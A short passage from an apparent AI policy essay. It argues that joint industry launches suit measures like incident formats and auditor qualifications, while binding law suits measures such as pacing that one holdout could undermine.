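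Joint launches therefore suit measures that still need testing and that most of the important developers already want, such as incident formats and qualifications for auditors. A law is better for measures that one determined holdout can ruin, and pacing is the clearest example. Companies that want such a law can support it at little risk, since it would bind them only if it also bound their rivals. For the same reason, their support is weak evidence of what they would do without the law.
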